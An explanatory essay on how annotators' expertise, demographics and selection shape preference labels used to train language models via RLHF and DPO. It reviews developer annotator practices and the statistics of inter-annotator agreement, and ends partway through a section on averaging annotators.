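# How Annotator Background and Expertise Shape Human Preference Labels for Language-Model Outputs

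## What a preference label is and how it trains a language model

A preference label is a recorded human judgement that one response from a language model is better than another, or a score from which such an ordering follows. Anyone who supplies these labels, whether paid, hired as a specialist or volunteering, is an annotator. Developers collect the labels after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pre-training makes a model fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but it does not produce a well-behaved assistant. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce whatever patterns its text contained, including harmful and biased ones. Preference labels help to correct this, and the best-known way of using them is reinforcement learning from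 human feedback (RLHF).

Many annotators are crowdworkers recruited through online task platforms, which usually do not check credentials in the subject at hand. Others are clinicians, lawyers or writers whom developers hire for their expertise. When the response is a story, a piece of advice or a reply to someone in distress, there is no agreed correct answer, and two careful people can choose differently between the same two responses. Annotators' backgrounds may therefore shape how a model writes and advises. Whether they do depends partly on how training uses annotators' choices to change the model.

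### What the annotator sees

In the simplest form of preference labeling, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which three annotators without special expertise compared 150 pairs of responses. The responses were marked only A and B and shown in random order, and the annotators weren't told whether each came from the model before or after the training under study.

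The exact question matters more than one might expect. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared a machine-written answer with a real user's answer to the same question on a discussion platform. They had to say which answer looked more like the work of a real user, and also which one they would prefer to like or endorse. A student could sensibly pick one answer for the first question and the other for the second. (Both studies used their labels to evaluate models, but annotators who produce training data do much the same thing.)

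Some projects ask for a score instead, say from 1 to 7, and derive the ordering from the scores. Others ask for a ranking of several responses, which they then split into pairs, so ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives thirty-six. One reason pairs are popular is that people notice subtle differences better, and vary less, when they choose between two items than when they score one, according to earlier findings cited in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). A direct choice also removes differences in how harshly people score, because an annotator who would take a point off everything takes it off both responses and makes the same choice. However, a bare choice does not record how much better the winner was, whether both responses were bad, or why the annotator chose it.

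### From choices to a reward model

Training needs a number that it can push upwards, and a pile of choices is not yet a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors in sport. It gives every response a hidden score, r, and ties the scores to the choices. For a prompt x and responses A and B, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

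P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%; by 2, about 88%; and by 3, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

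A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce these scores. Developers often start from a copy of the language model itself and add a final layer that outputs a single number. The training data are triples: a prompt, the response that the annotator chose and the response that the annotator rejected. For each triple the network incurs a loss of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. If the network already scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and little changes. If it has them the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large.

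The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a larger penalty from the score the further the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on. The reward model applies whatever the annotators favoured in the pairs they read to prompts and responses they never saw.

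Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same triples and skips the separate reward model. Their starting point is a known solution to the problem in the last paragraph. For any reward r, the best language model π under the drift penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

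r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here y is a response, π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

−log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

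DPO training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it changes very little about the annotators' role because it uses the same formula and labels.

### The missing annotator

The triple does not identify the annotator who made the choice, and neither does the formula, since r takes only a prompt and a response. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the underlying assumption that all annotators are identical and every comparison is an independent draw from one distribution.

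Suppose that 100 people label one pair and 70 of them choose A. If the reward model is free to fit this pair by itself, its predicted probability for A will match the observed 70%, which puts the gap between the two scores at log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 people are a little unsure and would each choose A seven times out of ten, or 70 are certain that A is better and 30 are certain that B is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when annotators differ and the data hold only pairwise choices, no finite amount of data identifies the underlying mix of preferences.

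Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but never reaches the reward model, and the annotator's identity is one of their main examples. They imagine a company that builds a college-admissions chatbot and asks its customers which responses help them. Most customers come from high-income families, so most prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers are high-income, the paper's illustrative figure, and every customer chooses by their own need, the reward model scores the grant information about 1.4 points below the alternative. Training then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less to everyone, including students who cannot afford college without it.

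Standard practice treats the 20% as noise. Simulations of annotators often make the same assumption. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the simulated annotators all work from one true score per response and sometimes mislabel a pair, more often when the scores are close. One setting controls their accuracy, from random guessing to perfect labeling, but no setting lets them hold different views about which response is better.

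Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but differences in knowledge or values do not. More labels from the same pool only give a more precise estimate of that pool's mix of knowledge and values. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting for individual raters, adds that a model fit to the average rater may not match any actual rater.

Researchers can account for differences between annotators if they have recorded who gave each label. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements on mental-healthcare questions with five answer options, added two terms per annotator to the ordinary formula: an offset for how strict or lenient each clinician was, and a slope for how strongly their ratings responded to differences. With these terms, the answer that the question's creator preferred always ranked in the top three, whereas the ordinary formula sometimes ranked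 it last. The paper acknowledges that this test is not ideal, since it treats the creator's answer as the truth. Other variants estimate each annotator's reliability and give unreliable annotators less weight. These are good at catching people who click at random, but I expect problems when a few specialists disagree with a lay majority, because a consistent minority can look much like an unreliable one.

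### Subjective and checkable outputs

Preference labels don't matter much when a program can mark the response. A few lines of code can check a model's answer to 17 × 24 by comparing it with 408, so that answer is a checkable output. A bedtime story about a lost dog is a subjective output, because nobody can settle its quality by checking it against a correct answer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the same distinction between "verifiable" tasks, such as mathematics and code, and tasks with subjective criteria, such as creativity, where the reward has to come from human feedback, a learned preference model or another model's labels.

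Many responses contain both facts that annotators can look up, such as the dose in advice about a medicine, and qualities they have to judge for themselves, such as the tone of that advice.

Developers have good reasons to prefer checking answers with a program. A program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the language model can exploit. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible and keeping learned rewards for things like open-ended helpfulness. As programs take over the tasks with right answers, the remaining human labels are increasingly for tasks where it matters who is judging.

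### Three readers, and three senses of "background"

In an invented example, a user writes, "My father died two months ago and my mother wants me to move back home. I have a job I love in another city. What should I do?" Response A is warm. It acknowledges the grief, assures the user that they have a right to their own life, and suggests a kind but firm no. Response B is drier. It suggests putting off any permanent decision for some months, arranging a long visit, and working out with relatives what help the mother needs.

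A lay reader might choose A because it is comforting and answers the question. A bereavement counsellor might choose B because people often regret large decisions made soon after a death. A reader from a place where a widowed parent normally lives with a grown child might also choose B, but because A treats the mother's request as an imposition, while this reader sees meeting it as an ordinary family obligation. The dataset records one vote for A and two for B.

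None of the three annotators has made a mistake, and they may be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator could give the same label again next month, so checks on self-consistency would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and that the standard assumptions probably hold well enough in those cases.

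The word "background" often covers several differences between these readers that have different remedies. Expertise is verified training or professional practice in the subject of the response, which the counsellor has before the project begins. Task training is what the project supplies, such as written instructions, worked examples and corrections. A crowdworker may have had weeks of task training and know nothing about bereavement, while the counsellor may have had no task training. Demographic identity includes characteristics such as age, sex, nationality and religion. It can bring relevant experience and different values, but it is not a skill and cannot be taught.

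The remedy depends on which of these causes the disagreement. If lay readers miss a risk that a counsellor would see, the developer needs counsellors as annotators. If annotators disagree about whether warmth or prudence should take priority, clearer instructions may settle it. If they disagree about what children owe their parents, the developer still has to decide whose view the model should reflect, whatever the annotators' credentials or instructions. Coyne draws a related distinction between annotators who stand in for the designers, those who supply evidence and those who represent a population.

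In real data, the three senses are hard to separate. Specialist pools usually differ from crowdworker pools in education, age, pay and country as well as knowledge, and they often receive different instructions. A difference between their labels is therefore not necessarily an effect of expertise.

### Where human labels are still in use

Human labels are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside rewards from automatic checking and rewards from rubrics, which break quality down into explicit criteria for a model to score. A single training run can combine these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of the same name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and model-based verifiers for scientific and mathematical problems. For tasks without a verifiable answer,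 the model's developers trained a reward model on curated preference pairs, using the same kind of loss as above. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) also separates rewards for tasks with verifiable answers from rewards for tasks without them.

Models also write preference labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines these labels as biased whenever the model's probability of preferring one response differs from the human probability. Human judgement is therefore still the standard, even where people supply few of the labels. But the definition treats the human probability as a single quantity, and for the bereavement prompt its value would depend on which people one asked.

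Developers say little about how many human labels they still buy. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but gives no quantities or subjects. These workers now include specialists as well as generalists. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a news feature, describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge that recruit lawyers, bankers, coders and journalists to write prompts and grade model outputs for AI companies. Scale AI's *Expert AI Training Data*, a sales page, lists "model preference ranking" among the projects for its finance specialists.

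## How developers choose annotators and what they ask them to represent

The fullest public accounts of who gives preference labels come from two 2022 papers. One describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, and the other describes an early Anthropic assistant. Both companies have since replaced these models many times, but their later documents, up to August 2025, describe annotators in far less detail.

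### OpenAI: screening for agreement

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI. Some of the prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted annotators who would notice harmful content and consider how different groups might react to it. They assessed candidates in four ways:

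1. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
2. Candidates ranked several responses to real prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

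The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and a score of 6 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so the fourth question partly substituted for demographic quotas.

After hiring annotators, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and told annotators to skip items that required expertise they lacked. Pairs of these annotators agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. A second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

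Because of cost, most comparisons received a label from only one contractor. Hiring therefore mattered a great deal, because with one label per pair, aggregation cannot restore a point of view that screening removed.

### Anthropic: choosing people by their conversations

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started with US-based workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online task platform. Each worker chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, called red-teaming, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

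Roughly 20 people soon accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with those who wrote sophisticated and varied ones. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also be good judges of responses. They did not filter workers by agreement, and later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

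The paper gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. The researchers also had workers review one another's conversations, and considered using each worker's reviewing performance to estimate the quality of their own conversations. The reviewing scores matched the researchers' spot-checks poorly. The scores were noisy, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that writing good conversations and judging responses well may be different skills.

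The project ended up with about 30 "select" workers, roughly half of them from Upwork, and a larger general group from MTurk who mostly did red-teaming. Both papers include a demographic survey.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
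| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |

OpenAI's annotators were younger and more educated than either of Anthropic's groups, and few were American. In a small survey of them, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Anthropic's researchers had tried MTurk workers from other countries but found the quality of their data considerably lower. They based this on spot-checks and acknowledge that they did no systematic study.

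These surveys count every person once, although some people gave far more labels than others. About half of Anthropic's select workers came from MTurk, but they usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. MTurk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, while Upwork paid by the hour. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of the 324 US-based red-teamers produced some 80% of the attacks. The red-teamers as a group were also more educated than the US population, with 66% holding at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census. Because a reward model learns from labels, the demographics of the most prolific annotators matter most, and counting each person once can obscure them.

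### What developers disclose now

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google published this level of detail in 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan et al., 2022), the paper on one of its dialogue models, reports demographics for the annotators, including the 116 people who labeled responses for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that the pool might not reflect the model's users.

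Later documents contain much less information about annotators. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared annotators. The survey covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Most of what Chalkidis found came from the early papers, because later reports concentrate on benchmark results and new capabilities.

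Chalkidis found no further information about how annotators were hired or screened for GPT-4 and its successors, and none at all for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen models. Google mentioned considering gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in certain data projects for the first Gemini, but did not make clear whether those projects included preference labeling. Meta tested the people who wrote training examples for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics. It is unclear whether the annotators who made Llama 2's roughly 1.4 million comparisons took the same tests, and Meta did not disclose how many there were or their demographics.

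Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 contain much the same brief statement about data work platforms as its 2026 system card. Developers may now screen annotators more thoroughly than they did in 2022, but outsiders cannot check.

The brokers in bianet's feature and Scale AI's sales page show that credentials matter for at least some labeling work. But none of the developer statements Chalkidis collected specifies what share of preference labels comes from credentialed professionals, so it is hard to tell whether specialists supply most of the labels for a subject or only a small, expensive fraction.

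Developers may also hire professionals without using their judgement as the standard. In 2022, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write example conversations but had crowdworkers do the judging. The crowdworkers preferred the assistant's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution against reading much into that figure. It measures what crowdworkers like, and other writers might have judged the same conversations differently.

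### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether 40 contractors or 30 crowdworkers are the right annotators depends on what their labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator can have.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. A good annotator predicts what the designers would choose, so it makes sense to hire people who agree with them and drop people who don't. Designers can ask annotators which response best fits company policy, and worked examples help. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave Scale AI about 100 comparisons of their own to show what they wanted. Disagreement in this role is error, and the designers can overrule any label. A demographically narrow pool is not a fault in itself if its members predict the designers' choices well.

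In the evidence role, annotators tell the developer something the developer doesn't already know. Sometimes the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. The developer should then choose annotators who know the subject, may exclude people who don't, and should ask a question that draws on that knowledge. If two pharmacists disagree about a dose, at least one is wrong, and the developer can check a reference or ask more pharmacists. Agreement is reassuring only if the annotators reach their answers independently, because people who were taught the same error can agree on it.

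Annotators can also provide evidence of what a population believes or prefers, such as whether people in a country would find a joke offensive. Collecting this evidence is more like running an opinion poll. The developer needs a representative sample, or people who know the community unusually well, and can ask whether most people would take offence. If 30% of a representative sample finds the joke offensive, that figure is the result. A majority vote would discard it, and removing annotators for disagreeing would bias it.

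In the authority role, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are, much as a voter's choice counts whether or not it is wise. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Instructions should make the stakes clear, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a given response. Disagreement is normal in this role, and the developer needs a fair way to settle it, perhaps by giving extra weight to a minority that would otherwise always lose.

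One objection is that annotators work for the developer and so cannot have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies whose decisions they then have to respect. Such an arrangement is possible, but a developer would have to give up a lot of control to adopt it. Contractors have little independence if the developer can drop them for giving unwelcome answers.

Some of these roles are compatible. A jury, for example, combines authority and evidence, because its authority comes partly from random selection and partly from juries' tendency to get the facts right. Extension and authority conflict directly, because training annotators to match the designers removes the independence that their authority depends on. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves aim to follow the facts or the community.

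Coyne recommends splitting labeling into separate dimensions and choosing a role for annotators in each. Annotators might act as extensions when judging a chatbot's tone, as factual evidence when judging a medical dose, and as authorities when judging a politically controversial refusal. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each dimension counts in the final reward. Coyne acknowledges this difficulty and points out that the same three roles arise again in setting those weights.

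### How the two cases fit

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and the screening of annotators fits that label because candidates did well if they flagged, ranked and wrote as the researchers would have. The strongest textual support is Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But that is the second of four influences they list. The first is the annotators' own preferences, and the other two concern OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data and who were not representative of everyone the model would affect.

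The instructions also asked annotators to represent different people's preferences. During training, annotators had to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, which meant estimating someone else's preference. They also had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, a priority the researchers set and then reversed for the final evaluations. For borderline cases in those evaluations, the researchers asked which response the annotator would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites a personal preference.

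Coyne treats the tests on sensitive speech as moving away from extension and towards evidence. This seems right for the fourth criterion, where candidates named the groups they felt able to speak about, but less so for the flagging test, where the researchers scored candidates' flags against their own. A candidate who flagged an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

Coyne classes Anthropic's project as one that treats workers' judgements as evidence. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for light quality control. The project also selected workers by the quality of their conversation, which is closer to a test of judgement than of obedience. Coyne's main reservation is that researchers discussed hard cases with the select workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers'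 judgement into evidence that was supposed to be independent.

The written guidance went further than the Slack channel. It included sample responses with verdicts, told workers never to reward made-up facts, and advised them to value humility on sensitive questions. On honesty, then, workers were largely applying the developers' judgment. On what counts as helpful in an ordinary conversation, their labels were closer to evidence, though it is unclear from the paper whether they were evidence about some fact or about people's preferences. If they were evidence about preferences, about 30 people chosen for their conversation are a poor sample.

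Leaving the meaning to annotators also makes their labels harder to interpret. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare annotators with judges who must weigh conflicting principles. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration, and the best reply depends on whether the annotator puts accuracy, referral to a doctor or reassurance first. They examined Anthropic's released preference data and another safety dataset, and concluded that annotators had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Choosing against a principle is not always careless, especially when the developer has asked for intuitions. But if annotators settle such conflicts differently and nobody records how, their labels are weak evidence about any one principle.

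Neither project meets the conditions for authority, because neither drew its annotators at random from a population or promised to be bound by their choices. Ouyang and colleagues also state that they are not claiming their annotators are the right source of preferences.

### Selecting people for agreement

Suppose a developer needs people to judge replies to grieving users. Of 100 candidates, 60 prefer warm replies and 40 prefer prudent ones, so two candidates picked at random agree about 52% of the time. The developer's researchers also prefer warm replies, and their screening test removes 30 of the 40 candidates who don't. Two people picked at random from the remaining 70 agree about 75% of the time.

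Nobody has changed their mind, and the replies are the same. If the developer now cites the 75% as evidence that warm replies are better, the argument is circular, because agreement rose when the dissenters left. This does little harm in the extension role, where the aim was to reproduce the researchers' taste, but in the evidence role it hides the disagreement that the developer was supposed to measure.

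Screening can also raise agreement for a good reason, by removing people who misread the task or click at random. The agreement rate doesn't show how much of the rise came from removing careless annotators and how much from removing dissenting ones. A developer could find out more by checking whether rejected candidates answered consistently and gave sensible explanations, or by keeping an unscreened group for comparison.

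OpenAI had a group of unscreened annotators, who agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did (77.3% against 72.6%). The screening may have favoured people who were alert to how different groups might react, and such people may find more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged pairs of different difficulty. The InstructGPT figures provide no evidence that screening inflated agreement, but the circularity still limits what an agreement rate can prove after selection.

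When annotators choose their own topics, selecting them for agreement can distort the conversations collected as well as the pool of annotators. Bai and colleagues found that annotators who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because the two responses became harder to tell apart as conversations grew more sophisticated. A strict agreement filter would have penalised these annotators and left the project with easier conversations.

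Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the annotators whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to please those annotators, quirks included, but not that their labels capture what the developer cares about. OpenAI's second group, whose members had given no training labels, was partly a response to this problem. But both groups came from the same two vendors, so the evaluation would have missed any outlook that the vendors' workers shared.

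## How agreement and consistency are measured

OpenAI's 72.6% and Anthropic's 63% both measure raw agreement, which is the share of items that two people labeled the same way, out of all the items they both labeled. Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across projects, because two annotators who never read the responses would still agree on some of them. How often they would agree depends on how many labels they can choose from and how often they use each one.

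### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa allows for this lucky agreement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

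When annotators choose between two responses in random order, P_e is usually close to 0.5. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in model responses, annotators who didn't declare a tie picked the left-hand response about 51% of the time. With P_e at 0.5, kappa equals 2P_o − 1. If choices in the earlier projects were equally balanced, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26.

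When one label is much more common than the other, chance agreement rises, which lowers kappa even if raw agreement stays the same. The tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) constructs two tables that both have 85% raw agreement. With balanced labels, kappa is 0.70. With one dominant label, chance agreement rises to 78% and kappa falls to 0.32, although the raters are no worse. *PairPref* (2026) contains an extreme case from real data. In a quality check of 200 pairs, one annotator accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but kappa is 0. The sample had almost no bad pairs, so it could not show whether the two annotators would have rejected the same ones. Harm labels have the same problem when nearly all the responses are harmless.

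Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement between two labels. For choices, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For scores, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful because crowdworkers rarely label every item. When two annotators choose between categories and label every item, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa. James treats the two as equal, but they can differ because kappa uses each annotator's own label proportions, while alpha pools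 them.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recruited 300 crowdworkers to relabel 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's preference data, with three people on each pair. Alpha was 0.25. For balanced choices, this means that two annotators agreed a little over 62% of the time. Their choices matched the original label 59% of the time.

An alpha of 0.25 falls below Krippendorff's recommended minimums, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports as 0.800 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. de Langis and colleagues describe 0.25 as fair and typical of subjective tasks, and James cites other researchers who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for such tasks. Even if 0.25 is typical, it means that one person's choice is a poor guide to another's. Like raw agreement, it doesn't show whether the disagreement comes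 from carelessness or taste.

### Scores and severity offsets

Suppose two annotators score the same three responses from 1 to 5. The lenient annotator gives 5, 4 and 3, and the strict annotator gives 3, 2 and 1. They rank the responses identically, even though they give each response a different score.

For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. It has several versions. ICC(2,1) treats both the responses and the annotators as random samples from larger populations, and it measures the reliability of a single annotator's score:

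ICC(2,1) = σ²_response / (σ²_response + σ²_annotator + σ²_residual)

Each σ² is a variance. To estimate them from n responses and k annotators, researchers calculate a mean square for the responses (MS_R), one for the annotators (MS_A) and one for whatever is left over (MS_E):

ICC(2,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + k(MS_A − MS_E)/n]

In the example, the three responses have average scores of 4, 3 and 2, so MS_R = 2. The two annotators have averages of 4 and 2, so MS_A = 6. The response and annotator averages together determine every score exactly, so MS_E = 0. ICC(2,1) is therefore 2 / (2 + 2 × 6/3) = 2/6, or 0.33. The variance components are 1 for responses, 2 for annotators and 0 for the residual.

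The other measures give very different values for the same six scores.

| Measure | Value | What counts as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on scores | 0% | Any difference in score |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.13 | Any difference in score, after allowing for chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0 | The size of each difference, including a constant offset |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.33 | A constant offset, or different views of particular responses |
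| Pearson correlation | 1 | Departures from a straight-line relationship, but not an offset |
| Raw agreement on pairwise choices | 100% | Choosing a different winner |

The two annotators differ by a severity offset, a constant tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. This offset reduces agreement on scores but cancels out when an annotator chooses directly between two responses. Annotators can therefore have a low ICC and still give perfectly consistent preference labels. A developer who discarded these annotators because of their ICC of 0.33 would lose good comparisons.

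This protection works only if the same person judges both responses. Suppose the strict annotator scores the best response and the lenient annotator scores the second best. The best response gets a 3, the other gets a 4, and a developer who turns the scores into an ordering will train the model to prefer the worse response. Offsets can also damage a single annotator's ordering at the ends of the scale. If the strict annotator would give two bad responses a 1 and a 0 but the scale stops at 1, both get a 1 and their order is lost.

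One remedy is to estimate each annotator's severity and remove it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for human ratings of summaries, using a many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists developed for tests and examinations:

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

Here θ_i is the quality of summary i, ρ_r is the severity of annotator r, δ_d is the difficulty of getting a high score on quality dimension d, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from score c to score c + 1. Increasing an annotator's severity by 1 divides their odds of giving the higher of two adjacent scores by about 2.7. The model can distinguish a strict annotator from a bad batch of summaries only if enough shared items link the annotators, directly or through other annotators.

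Comparisons may have advantages besides cancelling severity. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the aesthetics of images both by choosing between pairs and by scoring each image. The researchers converted each annotator's scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, which removes any constant offset. Agreement was still higher for direct choices, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several annotators) of 0.373, against 0.306 for the converted scores. This result is for images, however, and de Langis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found choices and ratings about equally reliable for text.

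The same person can also give conflicting answers under the two methods. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic gambling experiment in which people chose one option directly but put a higher value on the other. Converting scores into preference labels therefore assumes that the annotator would have chosen the higher-scoring response, which is usually reasonable but can be wrong.

### Where background appears

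The residual in ICC(2,1) combines two things that matter separately here. One is an annotator's own view of a particular response, and the other is plain inconsistency. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which analyses ratings of mental-health responses, separates them:

σ²_total = σ²_response + σ²_annotator + σ²_annotator×response + σ²_error

Suppose counsellors and lay annotators score the two replies to the grieving user, one warm and one prudent. If everyone scores the prudent reply higher, the difference is in the response part. If counsellors give every reply a point less than lay annotators do, the difference is in the annotator part. This group effect would show up in a comparison of average scores, but it wouldn't change which reply either group chooses.

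Suppose counsellors give the warm reply 3 and the prudent one 5, while lay annotators do the opposite. Both groups have an average score of 4, and so do both replies. A comparison of averages would show no effect of expertise, although the groups disagree about which reply is better. All the variation is in the annotator-by-response part. For preference labels, any effect of expertise or demographics on the choice of winner must be in this part.

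Expertise could also reduce the error part. A counsellor with a clear idea of what makes a good reply might give the same reply the same score a week later, while a lay annotator might not. The counsellor's labels would then be more useful even if the two groups gave the same scores on average.

If each annotator scores each response only once, an unusual score could be a settled opinion or a slip, so no calculation can separate annotator-by-response variation from error. Researchers need repeated labels from the same person to do that. Labels from a large group can partly substitute for repeated labels. If counsellors as a group consistently favour the prudent reply, slips are unlikely to explain the pattern, but the group's labels can't show whether differences between individual counsellors are opinions or slips.

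A project can detect an effect of background only if its annotators have different backgrounds. If every annotator is a lay reader who likes warmth, that shared taste doesn't make their scores differ, and it is counted in the response part. The data would show high reliability, and warmth would look like a property of good replies.

Reading habits also contribute to disagreement. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and had annotators uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what they read. People often decided before reaching the end of a response, skipping about 22 words of the one they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree. The pairs that prompt re-reading may differ from the ones that don't, so these findings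 don't show that making people re-read would improve agreement. They do suggest that some disagreement comes from hesitation or from reading different parts of the text, and neither has much to do with expertise or identity.

### Averaging several annotators

More annotators give a more reliable label. If a single annotator's score has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k annotators' scores:

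R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

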